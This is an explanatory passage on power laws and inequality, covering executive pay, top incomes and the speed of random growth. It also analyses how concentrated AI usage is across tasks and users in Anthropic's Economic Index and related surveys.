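| Density falls to zero in a straight line | 1/2 | 2.8 | square root of firm size | 2 |
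| Bell curve | 0 | about 8 | roughly firm size itself | about 1 |

Talent has no heavy tail in any of these cases. The heavy tail in pay is a power law transferred from the sizes of firms, and the distribution of talent determines how much of the inequality in firm size carries over to managers' pay. Gabaix and Landier take firm sizes as given and suppose that they come from some kind of random growth.

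Data on pay decide which row applies. Since the 1950s, many studies have found that a chief executive's pay rises with roughly the cube root of the firm's size, a pattern that Gabaix and Landier call Roberts's law. They therefore set β to 2/3. Under Zipf's law, rank times size is the same for every firm, so size can replace rank in the formula. Let n* be a reference firm, for which they choose the 250th largest. Then

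w(n) = D · S(n*)^(2/3) · S(n)^(1/3),

where D is the same for all firms.

A firm eight times the size of the reference firm pays its chief executive twice as much, since 8^(1/3) = 2. In Gabaix and Landier's figures for 2004, the reference firm was worth $25 billion and the corresponding pay was $8.34 million, both in 2000 dollars. The formula gives $16.7 million for a firm worth $200 billion. But if all firms became eight times larger, every chief executive would earn eight times as much, because each firm's rivals would also have more to gain from good managers.

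β was chosen to match the cube root, so the theory doesn't independently predict it. The theory does predict that the two powers add up to 1 if talent has the same percentage effect in firms of all sizes. Lucas's model conflicts with the cube root, because a manager's profit there is proportional to the number of workers, so a firm eight times as large would pay eight times as much.

### What the best manager is worth

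The formula also gives an estimate of how much talent differs among chief executives. Gabaix and Landier calculate that if the 250th largest firm could replace its chief executive for a year with the best one in the economy, at no extra cost, its value would rise by only 0.016%, or about $4 million. The best chief executive would earn 530% more than the 250th, an extra $44 million, so a firm of this size would not want to hire the best one at that pay.

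The 530% figure comes from the formula rather than from pay records. The calculation assumes that the largest firm is exactly 250 times the size of the 250th, which would have made the largest firm worth $6.25 trillion in 2004, far more than any American company was worth. The conclusion that differences in talent are small needs fewer assumptions. A firm worth $25 billion that declines to pay $25 million more for a better manager must expect that manager to add less than 0.1% to its value.

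This estimate reflects the market's guess about talent, based on past performance. Gabaix and Landier think the true differences are surely larger. The estimate also assumes that a chief executive changes a firm's earnings permanently. If the effect lasts only a year, the same pay implies that differences in talent change that year's earnings by a percentage about 15 times as large, given a typical ratio of share price to earnings.

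Even a small percentage of a large firm's value is a lot of money. Marko Terviö, whose work Gabaix and Landier build on, estimated that if the 1,000 best chief executives in 1999 had all been only as good as the 1,000th, the loss would have been between $25 billion and $37 billion. Their total pay was $5 billion. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Update on CEO pay* (2007) likewise argues that successful chief executives receive less than they add to the value of their firms. Competition should produce this result in the model, because a firm has to pay only enough to outbid its nearest rival, which is slightly smaller, and it keeps the rest of the gain.

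### Did larger firms cause the rise in executive pay?

Between 1980 and 2003, the average value of the 500 largest American firms rose sixfold after inflation, and so did the pay of their chief executives. If pay depended only on a firm's own size, it would have risen by a factor of only 6^(1/3), or about 1.8. The formula predicts the full sixfold rise once it includes the effect of the reference firm.

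Gabaix and Landier tested this on the 1,000 largest firms from 1992 to 2004. A 1% increase in a firm's own value was associated with 0.37% more pay, and a 1% increase in the value of the reference firm with another 0.72%. The sum, 1.09, is statistically indistinguishable from 1. The test for 1970 to 2003 is weaker because it compares only yearly averages. It gave estimates of 1.14 and 0.87 for two measures of pay, with standard errors of about 0.3, so it cannot rule out a much weaker relationship.

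Measuring size by market value also matters. The earnings of these firms rose by a factor of only 2.5, and the rest of the increase in value came from higher share prices relative to earnings. With earnings as the measure, the theory would explain less than half of the rise in pay. Gabaix and Landier chose market value because it predicted differences in pay among firms better than earnings or sales did. This is a reasonable choice, but it makes their result depend on whether chief executives became more productive whenever investors valued the same profits more highly.

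The theory fits earlier decades poorly. Carola Frydman and Raven Saks found that executive pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970. In the simplest version of the theory, median pay relative to firm value should stay constant, but in the 1950s and 1960s it was only 40% of its 1936 level, and by 2000 it had recovered to about 70%.

Gabaix and Landier concede that their model does not fit this period without changes, and they list possible reasons. More people may have acquired the skills to run a large company. Unions or social norms may have held pay down. Management may have been more routine, so talent mattered less. Companies may also have promoted from within instead of competing for each other's managers, as Japanese firms still tend to do. Marginal Revolution favours social conventions as the explanation and notes that the theory doesn't rule out their influence. But if norms could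 hold pay down for more than thirty years, weaker norms could explain part of the later rise, and the theory would overstate the effect of firm size.

Other economists, including Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried, attribute the rise to managerial power. In their view, chief executives have too much influence over the boards that set their pay. Stock options made it easier to raise that pay, because they looked like incentives and hid the cost from shareholders.

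Gabaix and Landier reply that, taken literally, this would mean the average chief executive takes about 80% of their pay from shareholders without justification, which they find implausible. They also used an index of shareholders' rights to check whether badly governed firms pay more. A two-standard-deviation deterioration in governance raised pay by about 11%, which is small compared with a sixfold increase. They admit that the index is a noisy measure, so the true effect is probably larger.

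In their own model, managerial power could also matter more than this comparison implies. Suppose 10% of firms decide to pay twice as much as other firms of the same size. Under the cube-root rule, a firm normally pays double only if it is eight times as large, so these firms bid for talent as if they were at least eight times their real size. Other firms then have to pay more to keep their managers, and in Gabaix and Landier's calculation all pay doubles. By the same formula, if about 23% of firms behaved this way, all pay would rise sixfold. A comparison of well and badly governed firms would miss most of this effect, because competition raises pay at both. If 10% of firms instead wanted to pay half as much as their competitors, overall pay would fall by only 9%.

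Critics have also pointed to weak incentives. In 1990 Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy found that chief executives gained only about $3 when their firm's value rose by $1,000. Gabaix argues that percentages are the better measure. If a 1% rise in a firm's value raises the executive's wealth by the same percentage at firms of every size, and pay follows the cube-root rule, then the dollars gained per $1,000 are inversely proportional to firm size to the power 2/3. A firm eight times as large would offer a quarter as much. Data for 1994 to 2008 follow this pattern, so a small dollar reward is weak evidence that the chief executive has captured the board.

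The theory also predicts differences between countries if each has its own market for managers. If the reference firm is eight times larger in one country than in another, a firm in the first country should pay four times as much as a firm of the same size in the second. Gabaix and Landier compared 17 countries, using a consulting firm's figures on pay at a typical company with $500 million in sales. Pay rose with the size of a country's large firms to the power 0.38, but the theory predicts 0.67. The standard error is 0.10, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, although the data are poor. Gabaix's later statement that this prediction "seem[s] to hold" is therefore generous. Japan fits especially badly, because there is no sign that executive pay kept up with the large rise in firm values there during the 1980s.

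### Incomes that grow until a rival takes over

Chief executives are only a small part of the top of the income distribution. *A Schumpeterian Model of Top Income Inequality* (Jones and Kim, 2014) cites evidence that top incomes also rose among doctors, lawyers and star athletes. The share of American wages going to the top 1% grew especially fast. The top 1% received about a quarter of the top 10%'s wages before 1980 and close to 40% by 2010. Jones and Kim describe this as a fall in the Pareto exponent from about 3 in the 1970s to about 1.8. Other countries changed less. In France, the top 1% share of all income rose only from 7.4% in the early 1980s to 9.0% in 2006–2008.

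Larger firms alone cannot explain a lower exponent. In Gabaix and Landier's formula, a sixfold increase in the size of all firms multiplies every chief executive's pay by six, so the ratios between their pay stay the same. Jones and Kim make the same point about skill. If income is w · x^a, where x is skill, a higher reward per unit of skill, w, makes all skilled people richer but does not change the exponent of the income distribution. Only a higher power a, or a more unequal distribution of skill, would lower it.

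Jones and Kim's own explanation starts with people who reach the top by creating something new. They call these people entrepreneurs, but the term also covers authors, surgeons with a new technique and managers who have earned a promotion. Each entrepreneur's income starts at y₀ and grows at rate μ. Each year there is a probability δ that someone with a newer idea displaces the entrepreneur, and the newcomer's income starts at y₀.

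The time that an entrepreneur has spent at the top is then exponentially distributed, so by the exponential rule income follows a power law:

P(income > y) = (y₀/y)^(δ/μ), so ζ = δ/μ.

For example, if income grows at 5% a year and the rate of displacement is 15% a year, ζ is 3. An entrepreneur then needs 46 years to reach ten times the starting income, and only one in a thousand gets there. If growth rises to 8.3%, ζ falls to 1.8, the time needed falls to 28 years, and 16 in a thousand get there.

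In the full model, entrepreneurs decide how hard to work. They divide their time between leisure and effort, which makes their income grow at φ per unit of effort. They also lose a fraction τ of their time to things such as regulation and red tape. They value leisure with weight b, and they discount the future at rate ρ. Jones and Kim show that the best choice of effort is

e = 1 − τ − b(ρ + δ)/φ,

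which makes average income growth

μ = φe = φ(1 − τ) − b(ρ + δ).

Better technology, such as the world wide web, raises φ, which increases both inequality and the growth of top incomes. A higher τ reduces both. Jones and Kim also expect lower top tax rates to raise μ. If a tax cut raised μ from 5% to 6% in the example, ζ would fall from 3 to 2.5, and the top 1% of entrepreneurs would receive 6% of the group's income instead of 5%.

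The effect of a tax depends on its design. Entrepreneurs in this model care about the logarithm of their income, so a tax that takes the same percentage from everyone would not change their effort, because it lowers that logarithm by the same amount however hard they work. A tax whose rate rises with income would reduce it, because it takes more of the gain from further growth. Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva, whose work Jones and Kim cite, suggest that top incomes may also have risen after tax cuts because lower rates encouraged people to seek a larger share of existing income rather than to create more.

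Competition has the opposite effect. More research, or fewer obstacles to new ideas, raises δ and makes top incomes more equal. In the full model, a competitor who displaces an entrepreneur takes over the product at its existing quality, so this lowers inequality only by discouraging effort, since people invest less in a position they expect to lose. When an entrepreneur leaves for other reasons, such as retirement, the successor starts from the bottom, which also lowers inequality directly.

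Inequality and economic growth can thus move in the same direction or in opposite directions. If established firms block a larger share of new ideas, displacement slows, which raises top inequality and lowers growth. If technology makes effort more productive, inequality rises without lowering growth. Jones and Kim note that a study by Aghion and colleagues seems to contradict their account of competition, because it found more top inequality in American states with more innovation. A possible reason is that counts of innovations include improvements by people already at the top, which would raise μ rather than δ.

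### Why simple random growth is too slow

Most theories of income based on random growth describe only the distribution that eventually emerges, not how long it takes to emerge. Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues studied the transition in *The Dynamics of Inequality* (2016). They assume that the logarithm of income changes by an average of μ a year, with random variation of standard deviation σ, and that workers retire at rate δ and new workers replace them. The *Online Appendix to "The Dynamics of Inequality"* (2016) derives this kind of growth from workers' decisions about how much time to spend building skills.

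Suppose that something changes, such as the amount of risk, and inequality begins to move towards a higher level. Gabaix and colleagues prove that the gap between the current distribution and the final one eventually closes at a rate of δ a year. If workers retire after an average of 40 years, δ is 2.5% and half the gap closes in about 28 years. In a version with no retirement but a floor on income, the rate is

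σ²ζ²/8.

With a standard deviation of 10% a year and a final ζ of 1.8, the rate is 0.4% a year, so half the gap takes about 170 years to close. A lower ζ reduces the rate further, so more unequal distributions take longer to form.

These rates describe the whole distribution, and the top moves more slowly. Without a floor, the average of income raised to a power k approaches its final value at the rate

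δ − kμ − k²σ²/2.

A higher k gives more weight to large incomes, and the rate falls to zero as k approaches ζ. With retirement at 2.5%, the same 10% standard deviation and a final ζ of 1.8, average income (k = 1) takes about 46 years to cover half the distance, compared with 28 years for the whole distribution.

The simple version of Jones and Kim's model shows why. Suppose again that growth rises from 5% to 8.3% while displacement stays at 15%. After 30 years, entrepreneurs who were already at the top before the change make up the richest 1.1%. The extra growth has made them all 2.7 times richer than they would have been, so the ratios between their incomes haven't changed and their exponent is still 3, although it is already 1.8 for everyone else. New large fortunes take time to grow, and even at the higher rate an income needs 55 years to reach a hundred times its starting level.

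Gabaix and colleagues conclude that simple random growth, with realistic values for risk and retirement, is about ten times too slow to explain the rise in American top incomes. Adding sudden jumps in income to the model doesn't make the distribution change faster, even though actual earnings do jump more than a bell curve would allow.

Lasting differences in growth rates make the tail respond faster. If some people's incomes grow very fast for several years, because of their talent or occupation, they reach the top quickly, and a change in their growth soon affects the tail. Suppose this group's incomes grow at 18% a year and 54% of the group leave it each year. For simplicity, suppose also that those who leave drop out of the top. Then ζ is 3, and if growth rises to 30%, ζ falls to 1.8, as in the earlier example. But after ten years only 0.5% of the group still follow the old exponent,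 compared with 22% in the slow-growing case. At 30% growth, a hundredfold increase in income takes 15 years.

Jones and Kim added a group of fast growers to their model and found that this group alone determines the exponent at the very top. Tax and earnings records support the assumption. Guvenen and colleagues, whom Jones and Kim cite, found that growth rates differ enormously among top earners. The same problem arises for firms, because random growth alone would take too long to produce the largest ones. As Erzo Luttmer put it, "Gibrat implies 750-year-old firms". The explanation for firms may be different, though, since fast growth among the Japanese firms that Arata and colleagues studied usually came from a single extraordinary year.

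Gabaix and colleagues also consider shocks that speed up the change by raising high incomes by a larger percentage than low ones. If technology or larger markets multiplied the logarithm of every income by 1.67, an exponent of 3 would become 1.8 at once. This follows from the transfer rule, with the power that links skill to pay rising over time. It is also closer to Rosen's theory, because the reward for a given difference in talent changes without needing time for fortunes to compound.

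Both solutions give lasting differences among people a larger role than simple random growth does. In the simple model, a person's place in the distribution depends mainly on age and past luck. With fast-growing groups, it also depends on talent or occupation. Either solution can produce a fast enough rise, so speed alone cannot show which is right. Records that follow the same people over time could help. If fast-growing groups drove the rise, new top earners would have climbed for several years, whereas under the other solution the existing top earners would have pulled away together.

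The size of the rise is uncertain. According to Gabaix and colleagues, all the commonly used series show the American top 1% share increasing by at least five percentage points between the 1970s and the mid-2010s, but some show a much larger increase. A good part of the rise came in 1987 and 1988, just after a tax reform sharply reduced top rates, and may reflect changes in how people reported their income. To the extent that it does, the true rise was slower and the case against simple random growth is weaker.

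## AI usage across tasks

People use AI models for thousands of kinds of work, but a few kinds, most of them in programming, account for a large part of the total. Since early 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index has counted conversations with the company's AI model, Claude, by work task. Anthropic's researchers describe the counts as a power law. They explain the pattern with two ideas also found in theories of firm sizes and top pay: lasting differences between units (here, how well AI suits each task) and people's choices. The published figures show extreme concentration, but a single power law fits them badly.

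### How the Index sorts conversations

The Index relies on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which contains nearly 20,000 short descriptions of work tasks. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) used a million conversations from one week in December 2024 as its starting sample, all from the free and Pro versions of Claude's chat product. The sample excluded business accounts and the API, the interface through which software uses a model.

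Claude did the sorting, but the full list of tasks was too long to fit into one prompt, so Handa and colleagues arranged it as a tree, with 12 broad groups at the top, 474 narrower groups in the middle and 19,530 O*NET tasks at the bottom. To build the tree, they turned each task description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouped descriptions with similar numbers, and had Claude name the groups.

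For each conversation, Claude first judged whether it related to an occupation's work. If it did, Claude chose the best-fitting of the 12 broad groups, then the best-fitting narrower group within it, and finally a single task. Each conversation counted once, regardless of length. Handa and colleagues also tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation and got similar results. For privacy, they dropped every task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts.

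They then checked 150 classifications by hand, using conversations that users had sent in as feedback, and found 95% acceptable at the top of the tree, 91% in the middle and 86% at the level of single tasks. But other tasks may have been acceptable too, because O*NET often lists nearly the same task under several occupations. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, therefore objects that assigning each conversation to one occupation's task hides that the same AI ability is useful in many occupations.

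The task also doesn't show who the user is. If someone asks Claude for a diet plan, the conversation counts towards a dietitian's task. About 23% of the conversations that passed the first screen were not for work.

In this first sample, 37% of the conversations involved tasks from computer and mathematical occupations. Use was also uneven within occupations. About 36% of occupations had some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only 4% had some in at least three quarters.

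### The claim of a power law

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, repeated the exercise with a million chat conversations from August 2025 and added a million API records from the same month. The bottom 80% of tasks accounted for only 12.7% of usage in chat and 10.5% in the API, with Gini coefficients of 0.84 and 0.86 respectively. They wrote that the two products follow "remarkably similar power law distributions across tasks".

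Their evidence for the shape is a rank–size plot that shows only tasks with at least 0.1% of usage. Clauset and colleagues showed with simulated data that a roughly straight line on such a plot is weak evidence for a power law.

Appel and colleagues infer from the concentration of usage that tasks differ enormously in how well they suit AI. They also take the similar Gini coefficients for chat users and API customers, which are different groups, as evidence that the same process matches AI's abilities to tasks in both products. But many different distributions have a Gini coefficient near 0.85, and the same classifier assigned both products' usage to the same list of tasks, so the similarity is weak evidence about the process.

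Appel and colleagues add in a footnote that models of such outcomes feature "underlying heterogeneity and intentional, optimizing decision-making", and they cite Gabaix's 2016 survey. This describes the models of Lucas and Melitz well, but it omits random growth, which requires neither underlying heterogeneity nor optimising decisions and which Gabaix treats as the central mechanism. The abstract of his earlier review also lists random growth first, followed by optimisation and the economics of superstars.

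The omission matters because random growth can create a power law, whereas matching and optimisation usually only transfer an existing one, for example from firm sizes to managers' pay. If AI usage follows a power law because people choose the tasks that suit AI best, then something else, perhaps how often each task arises, probably already followed one. Appel and colleagues don't identify what that something is.

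Random growth is not a promising explanation for why usage is concentrated in some tasks. Several of the biggest changes between the first sample and August 2025 had an obvious cause. The share of conversations about searching electronic sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% after Anthropic gave Claude web search. Internet and library research rose from 0.003% to 0.27%, a factor of 90, after the launch of a research mode. Appel and colleagues picked these tasks because they had changed a lot, so the figures can't test Gibrat's law, but they suggest that a task's growth depends on what the product can do.

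### Power law or lognormal?

The published figures allow a rough test of the label. The calculation below is not Anthropic's. It fits a power law and a lognormal to the Gini coefficient and the share of the bottom 80%, then compares what each implies for the share of the ten largest tasks, which was not used in the fit.

The test requires the number of tasks. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) counted over 3,000 tasks in chat conversations from November 2025, so 3,000 is a reasonable figure for August.

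Suppose usage follows a power law, so that the task of rank r has usage proportional to 1/r^b, where b is 1/ζ. With b = 1.1 and the largest task's usage set to 1, the usage of all 3,000 tasks adds up to 6.09. The bottom 2,400 tasks account for 0.78 of this, or 12.9%, and the Gini coefficient is 0.84. That share and the Gini coefficient are both close to the reported figures. The ten largest tasks account for 2.68, or 44% of the total.

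For the lognormal, let σ be the standard deviation of log usage, and let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Then

Gini coefficient = 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1,

share of the largest fraction p = Φ(σ − z_p),

where z_p is the point that a fraction p of the bell curve exceeds. With σ = 1.99, the Gini coefficient is 0.84 and the bottom 80% have 12.5%. Ten tasks out of 3,000 are a fraction of 0.0033, for which z_p is 2.71. Their share is therefore Φ(−0.72), or 23%, which is also the reported figure.

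| August 2025 | Gini coefficient | Share of bottom 80% | Share of top ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, reported | 0.84 | 12.7% | 23% |
| Power law, b = 1.1 | 0.84 | 12.9% | 44% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.99 | 0.84 | 12.5% | 23% |
| API, reported | 0.86 | 10.5% | 28% |
| Power law, b = 1.15 | 0.87 | 10.4% | 49% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2.09 | 0.86 | 10.6% | 27% |

The API figures lead to the same conclusion, which also doesn't depend much on the number of tasks. With 2,000 tasks, the top ten chat tasks would have a 47% share under the power law and 28% under the lognormal. With 4,000, the shares would be 42% and 21%.

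The largest task's share of chat usage also fits a lognormal better than a power law. The power law would put that share at 16%, while a lognormal would typically put it between 5% and 8%. According to Appel and colleagues, the largest chat task in November 2025 was modifying software to correct errors, at 6% of usage.

Under the lognormal, only about 180 of the 3,000 tasks have more than 0.1% of usage. On a rank–size plot with log usage on the vertical axis, these 180 lie close to a straight line with a slope of about −0.8, which is why the plot suggested a power law. The other 2,800 tasks would show how much the curve bends, but they fall below the cutoff.

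A power law may still hold among the most common tasks. If the top 180 followed an exact line with a slope of −0.8 (ζ = 1.25), the top ten would again have about 23%. The test is therefore evidence against a single power law for all tasks with an exponent near Zipf's, but it doesn't settle what happens in the upper tail. The dispute between Eeckhout and Levy over American towns and cities had a similar outcome.

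### Cutoffs and categories

The lognormal fits closely partly by luck, because it ignores the privacy cutoff. A million conversations spread over 3,000 tasks is an average of 333 per task, while the fitted lognormal has a median of 46. It puts more than a quarter of the tasks below 15 conversations, where Anthropic would have removed them.

A more realistic version assumes that usage across all tasks is lognormal, but that only tasks with more than 15 conversations appear in the data. Matching the share of the bottom 80% requires a σ of about 2.8, which gives the top ten tasks a share of about 35%. This is closer to the reported 23% than the power law's estimate, but no longer a good match. This version also implies that about 12,700 tasks fall below the cutoff, which is plausible because O*NET has 19,530 tasks in all.

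The Gini coefficient depends on the cutoff too. Including the roughly 16,500 missing tasks, and assuming they had no use, would raise the coefficient for chat from 0.84 to about 0.98. The two values describe inequality among different sets of tasks, so neither is wrong.

A bigger problem is that tasks are not natural units like people or firms. O*NET divides programming very finely. In August 2025, six programming tasks made up 18% of chat usage, and two of them, with 3.8% and 2.7%, were different wordings of "modify existing software to correct errors". Appel and colleagues combine 13 such tasks into two kinds of work, creating code (8.6%) and fixing it (13.3%). If O*NET had listed these two instead of the 13, the top ten tasks would have had roughly 30% of usage and the largest 13%, close to the 16% that the power law predicts. So some of the evidence against the power law may come from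 how the Department of Labor happens to describe programmers' jobs.

Usage looks more concentrated when tasks are grouped into broader categories. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) regroups data from several companies into 332 work activities. In Anthropic's data from early 2025, the ten largest activities had 46% of usage, about twice the share of the ten largest O*NET tasks. Saying that ten tasks have a quarter of all usage therefore means little unless the reader also knows how many tasks there are and how they were defined.

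Bick and colleagues compared the conversation data with a survey of American workers, conducted in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important activities for their occupation and marked the ones they did, then the ones they regularly used AI for. AI usage was much less concentrated in the survey than in the conversation data.

| Source | Gini coefficient | Largest activity | Top ten of 332 activities |
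|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of workers | 0.64 | 4.1% | 22% |
| Anthropic | 0.83 | 16.7% | 46% |
| OpenAI | 0.83 | 15.1% | 53% |
| Microsoft | 0.87 | 23.2% | 61% |

They attribute much of the gap to the classifiers, which usually see a conversation but not the user's occupation. The classifiers assigned more than 15% of the OpenAI chats to "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. When a lawyer asks for help with the wording of a contract, O*NET would class the work as preparing a legal document, but the conversation looks like editing. The classifiers therefore assign conversations from many occupations to activities with general names. The largest activity is editing in OpenAI's data, designing computer systems in Anthropic's and gathering information in Microsoft's.

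The survey would show less concentration than Anthropic's data even if the classifiers were perfect, because it counts whether a worker uses AI for an activity but not how often. A programmer who has fifty conversations a week about code and one about a sales report counts once for each activity. Workers could also choose from only ten activities. Claude users are also not typical workers, so a real preference for Claude among programmers would raise the concentration in Anthropic's data. The survey is good evidence that classifiers distort the ranking of tasks, but weaker evidence of how unequal the true volume of conversations is.

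### Why some tasks get so much more use

Bick and colleagues break the number of conversations about a task into three factors:

conversations = how common the task is × share of workers who use AI for it × conversations per use.

If the three factors vary independently, the variance of log usage is the sum of the variances of their logs. A σ of 1.99 then requires a log standard deviation of only 1.15 in each factor, so each is typically about three times its median or a third of it. Moderate differences in each factor are therefore enough to produce extreme differences in usage.

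The share of workers who use AI for a task may itself be the result of multiplying several factors. Appel and colleagues suggest that "O-Ring forces" play a part, referring to a theory the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer treated production as a series of steps in which any failure can ruin the output, so the output's value depends on the steps' success rates multiplied together. If each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed about 90% of the time, but if each succeeds 90% of the time, all ten succeed only about 35% of the time.

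For AI, the steps are conditions for using it. The model must be able to do the reasoning, the firm must be able to supply the data, and the regulator must allow it. If a task fails any one of these conditions, AI isn't used for it, even if it meets the other two perfectly. This sensibly explains why so many tasks have little or no usage, but multiplying many separate conditions tends to produce a lognormal distribution rather than a power law.

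Differences in success and adoption rates also can't explain the very top of the distribution, because neither rate can exceed 100%. Bick and colleagues found no activity for which more than 70% of workers used AI. All else equal, a task with a 60% adoption rate gets three times the usage of one with a 20% rate. But the largest chat task in November 2025 accounted for 6% of usage, about 180 times as much as the average task. Most of that gap must come from how common the task is, how many conversations each use takes, or the classifier.

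Some tasks are much more common than others. Appel and colleagues note that people debug software far more often than they negotiate circus contracts. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, directing an organisation's operations accounted for the most AI use. Only a third of the workers who did it used AI for it, but 43% of American workers are in occupations that include it. Designing computer systems had a higher adoption rate, 52%, but accounted for half as much AI use, because only 11.5% of workers are in occupations that include it.

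An Anthropic study released in November 2026 compares what researchers who use Claude use it for with how they spend their working time. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, data analysis took an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time and made up 33.7% of their Claude sessions. Its large share of chat use therefore mostly reflects how much data analysis researchers do anyway. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, its share was 48.1%, so the tool's suitability for the work seems to matter more there.

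The evidence on barriers fits the O-ring idea, though it doesn't show that the barriers multiply. Bick and colleagues predicted adoption from scores of how much AI could in principle help with each activity. The best set of scores explained 44% of the variation in adoption across activities. It predicted that 28% of workers would use AI to check documents for accuracy or compliance, but only 8% did. It also predicted 28% for preparing medical documents, but the actual figure was 15%. Bick and colleagues suspect that privacy, regulation and liability hold people back. For developing business or marketing plans, adoption was 52%, well above the predicted 28%.

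Some tasks may also see little AI use because the model lacks the information they require, even if it could otherwise do them well. In API records, Appel and colleagues found that tasks in which customers gave Claude 1% more text had only 0.38% more output. At that rate, a task with twice the output comes with about six times the input. A programmer can give Claude access to a folder of code, but much of what a sales team knows about a customer has never been written down.

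In the model of Bick and colleagues, people choose whether to adopt AI, and a worker uses it for a task if the productivity gain exceeds the cost of adopting it. The cost depends partly on the task and partly on the worker, who may or may not know how to use AI. Suppose that for most workers this cost equals 8% to 12% of output. If AI then improves so that the gain rises from 8% to 12%, almost everyone starts using it. A small difference between two tasks can have a large effect on usage in this range, but almost none once nearly everybody has adopted. In the models of Lucas and Melitz, by contrast, a 1% advantage has the same percentage effect at every size, which is necessary for a power law in the advantages to carry over to the outcomes. A choice with a threshold can therefore magnify differences between tasks without producing a power law.

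Price could in principle also magnify differences between tasks. API customers pay by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one, so tasks that involve more text cost more. Across broad occupational groups, Appel and colleagues found that a 1% higher cost goes with about 3% more usage. Computing tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks and still dominate usage. This is because complex work takes more tokens and is also worth more to customers.

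Appel and colleagues therefore compared tasks within the same occupational group and adjusted for how people work with Claude on each task. Tasks that cost 1% more had 0.29% less usage. By this estimate, a 10% cut in cost would raise usage by only about 3%, whereas in Melitz's model with a σ of 5, a price cut of that size would raise the quantity sold by 69%. Tasks at the 90th percentile of output length produce just over four times as much text as those at the 10th percentile. If their costs differed by the same factor, the cost difference would give the cheaper tasks only about 1.5 times as much usage.

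Appel and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and the estimated elasticity may be too low. The cost of a task depends on how much text customers send, and they probably send more when the result is valuable, which would hide some of their sensitivity to price. But even if the elasticity were several times larger, other causes would still explain most of the concentration.

### Is usage becoming more concentrated?

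The Economic Index has published the share of the ten largest tasks for several dates.

| Month of data | Chat | API |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21% | – |
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% |

Appel and colleagues date the first figure to January 2025, although Handa and colleagues sampled their tasks in December 2024. Each figure is based on about a million conversations, so even a change of one percentage point is too large to be random sampling error. It could still come from an unusual week, since each sample covers only about seven days, or from changes in the classifier.

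In January 2026, Appel and colleagues took the rising API figures as a sign that the most valuable uses keep producing outsized value even as models get better at other things. A month later, the chat figure had dropped to its lowest level yet. Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons. Programmers were moving from the chat product to Claude Code, whose traffic appears in the API data. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in many countries were on holiday. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. Nearly all the tasks had appeared in earlier samples, so usage had spread more evenly over familiar tasks rather than reaching new ones.

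The API figures are harder to interpret because of agents, which are AI systems that work through a job in many steps with little supervision. Each record in the API data is one call to the model and its response. Claude Code splits a programming job into many small calls, and the classifier labels them as distinct tasks. According to Anthropic, this is why the share of the top ten API tasks hardly changed even though coding grew.

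The number of calls per job and the way they are labelled can greatly distort how concentrated usage looks, even when customers want the same things. Suppose 100 customers each have one job for Claude. Ten want a bug fixed, and the other 90 all want different things. If every job takes one call, bug fixing accounts for 10% of the records, and the top ten tasks account for 19%. Suppose instead that an agent makes 50 calls to fix each bug, because it reads files, runs tests and edits code. Bug fixing then accounts for 500 of the 590 records, or 85%. If the classifier gives all these calls the same label, the share of the top ten tasks rises to 86%. If it spreads them evenly over 25 different coding tasks, that share is 34%.

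Agents therefore affect the measure in opposite ways. Counting every call gives coding more weight, but dividing the calls among many tasks makes coding look less concentrated. The rise in the API figure from 28% to 33% could mean that businesses were focusing on fewer tasks, or only that more of them were using agents. Counting whole jobs instead of calls would help show which explanation is right.

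Anthropic changed its method in the June 2026 report in response to such problems. It sampled conversations continuously instead of for one week, and grouped ordinary chat with Cowork, a product for longer agent sessions. It also classified conversations by what Claude produced, using more than 30 categories. Explanations were the most common, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard for the Index still listed its last update as 26 June.

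The new data also show that conversations vary widely in size. The median conversation that produces a blog post or an article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Among work conversations in chat and Cowork, building an app typically takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and an explanation takes about a fifth as many. One app therefore uses at least as much computing as 15 explanations, if tokens are a fair measure of computing. Ranking tasks by tokens would put programming even further ahead than ranking them by conversations.

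## AI usage across users

People are more natural units than O*NET tasks, so measuring AI usage by user avoids some of the problems with categories. Usage is again very unequal. About half of American adults don't use chatbots, and among people who do use AI, a small minority accounts for much of the total. Most figures on heavy users come from organisations that record their own users' tokens, payments or tasks. These figures cover different populations and periods, so none is an estimate for AI users in general.

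### How often people use AI

Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 51% of American adults surveyed in February 2026 said they did not use AI chatbots. Another 25% said they used them several times a week or less, 8% about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% almost constantly.

The share of American adults who used AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. Both figures come from polls by the research organisation Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos. The March poll had 2,021 respondents (Epoch AI, *Polling on AI usage*, 2026), so the sampling error on the 8% is only about one percentage point, far too small to explain the rise.

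The share of people who use AI daily is less certain. Pew's figure of 24% is three times what Epoch AI found two weeks later, probably because Pew asked people to describe their habits, while Epoch asked on how many days they had used AI in the past week. In October, Epoch changed the highest answer to "5 or more days", so its newer polls cannot be used to extend the series.

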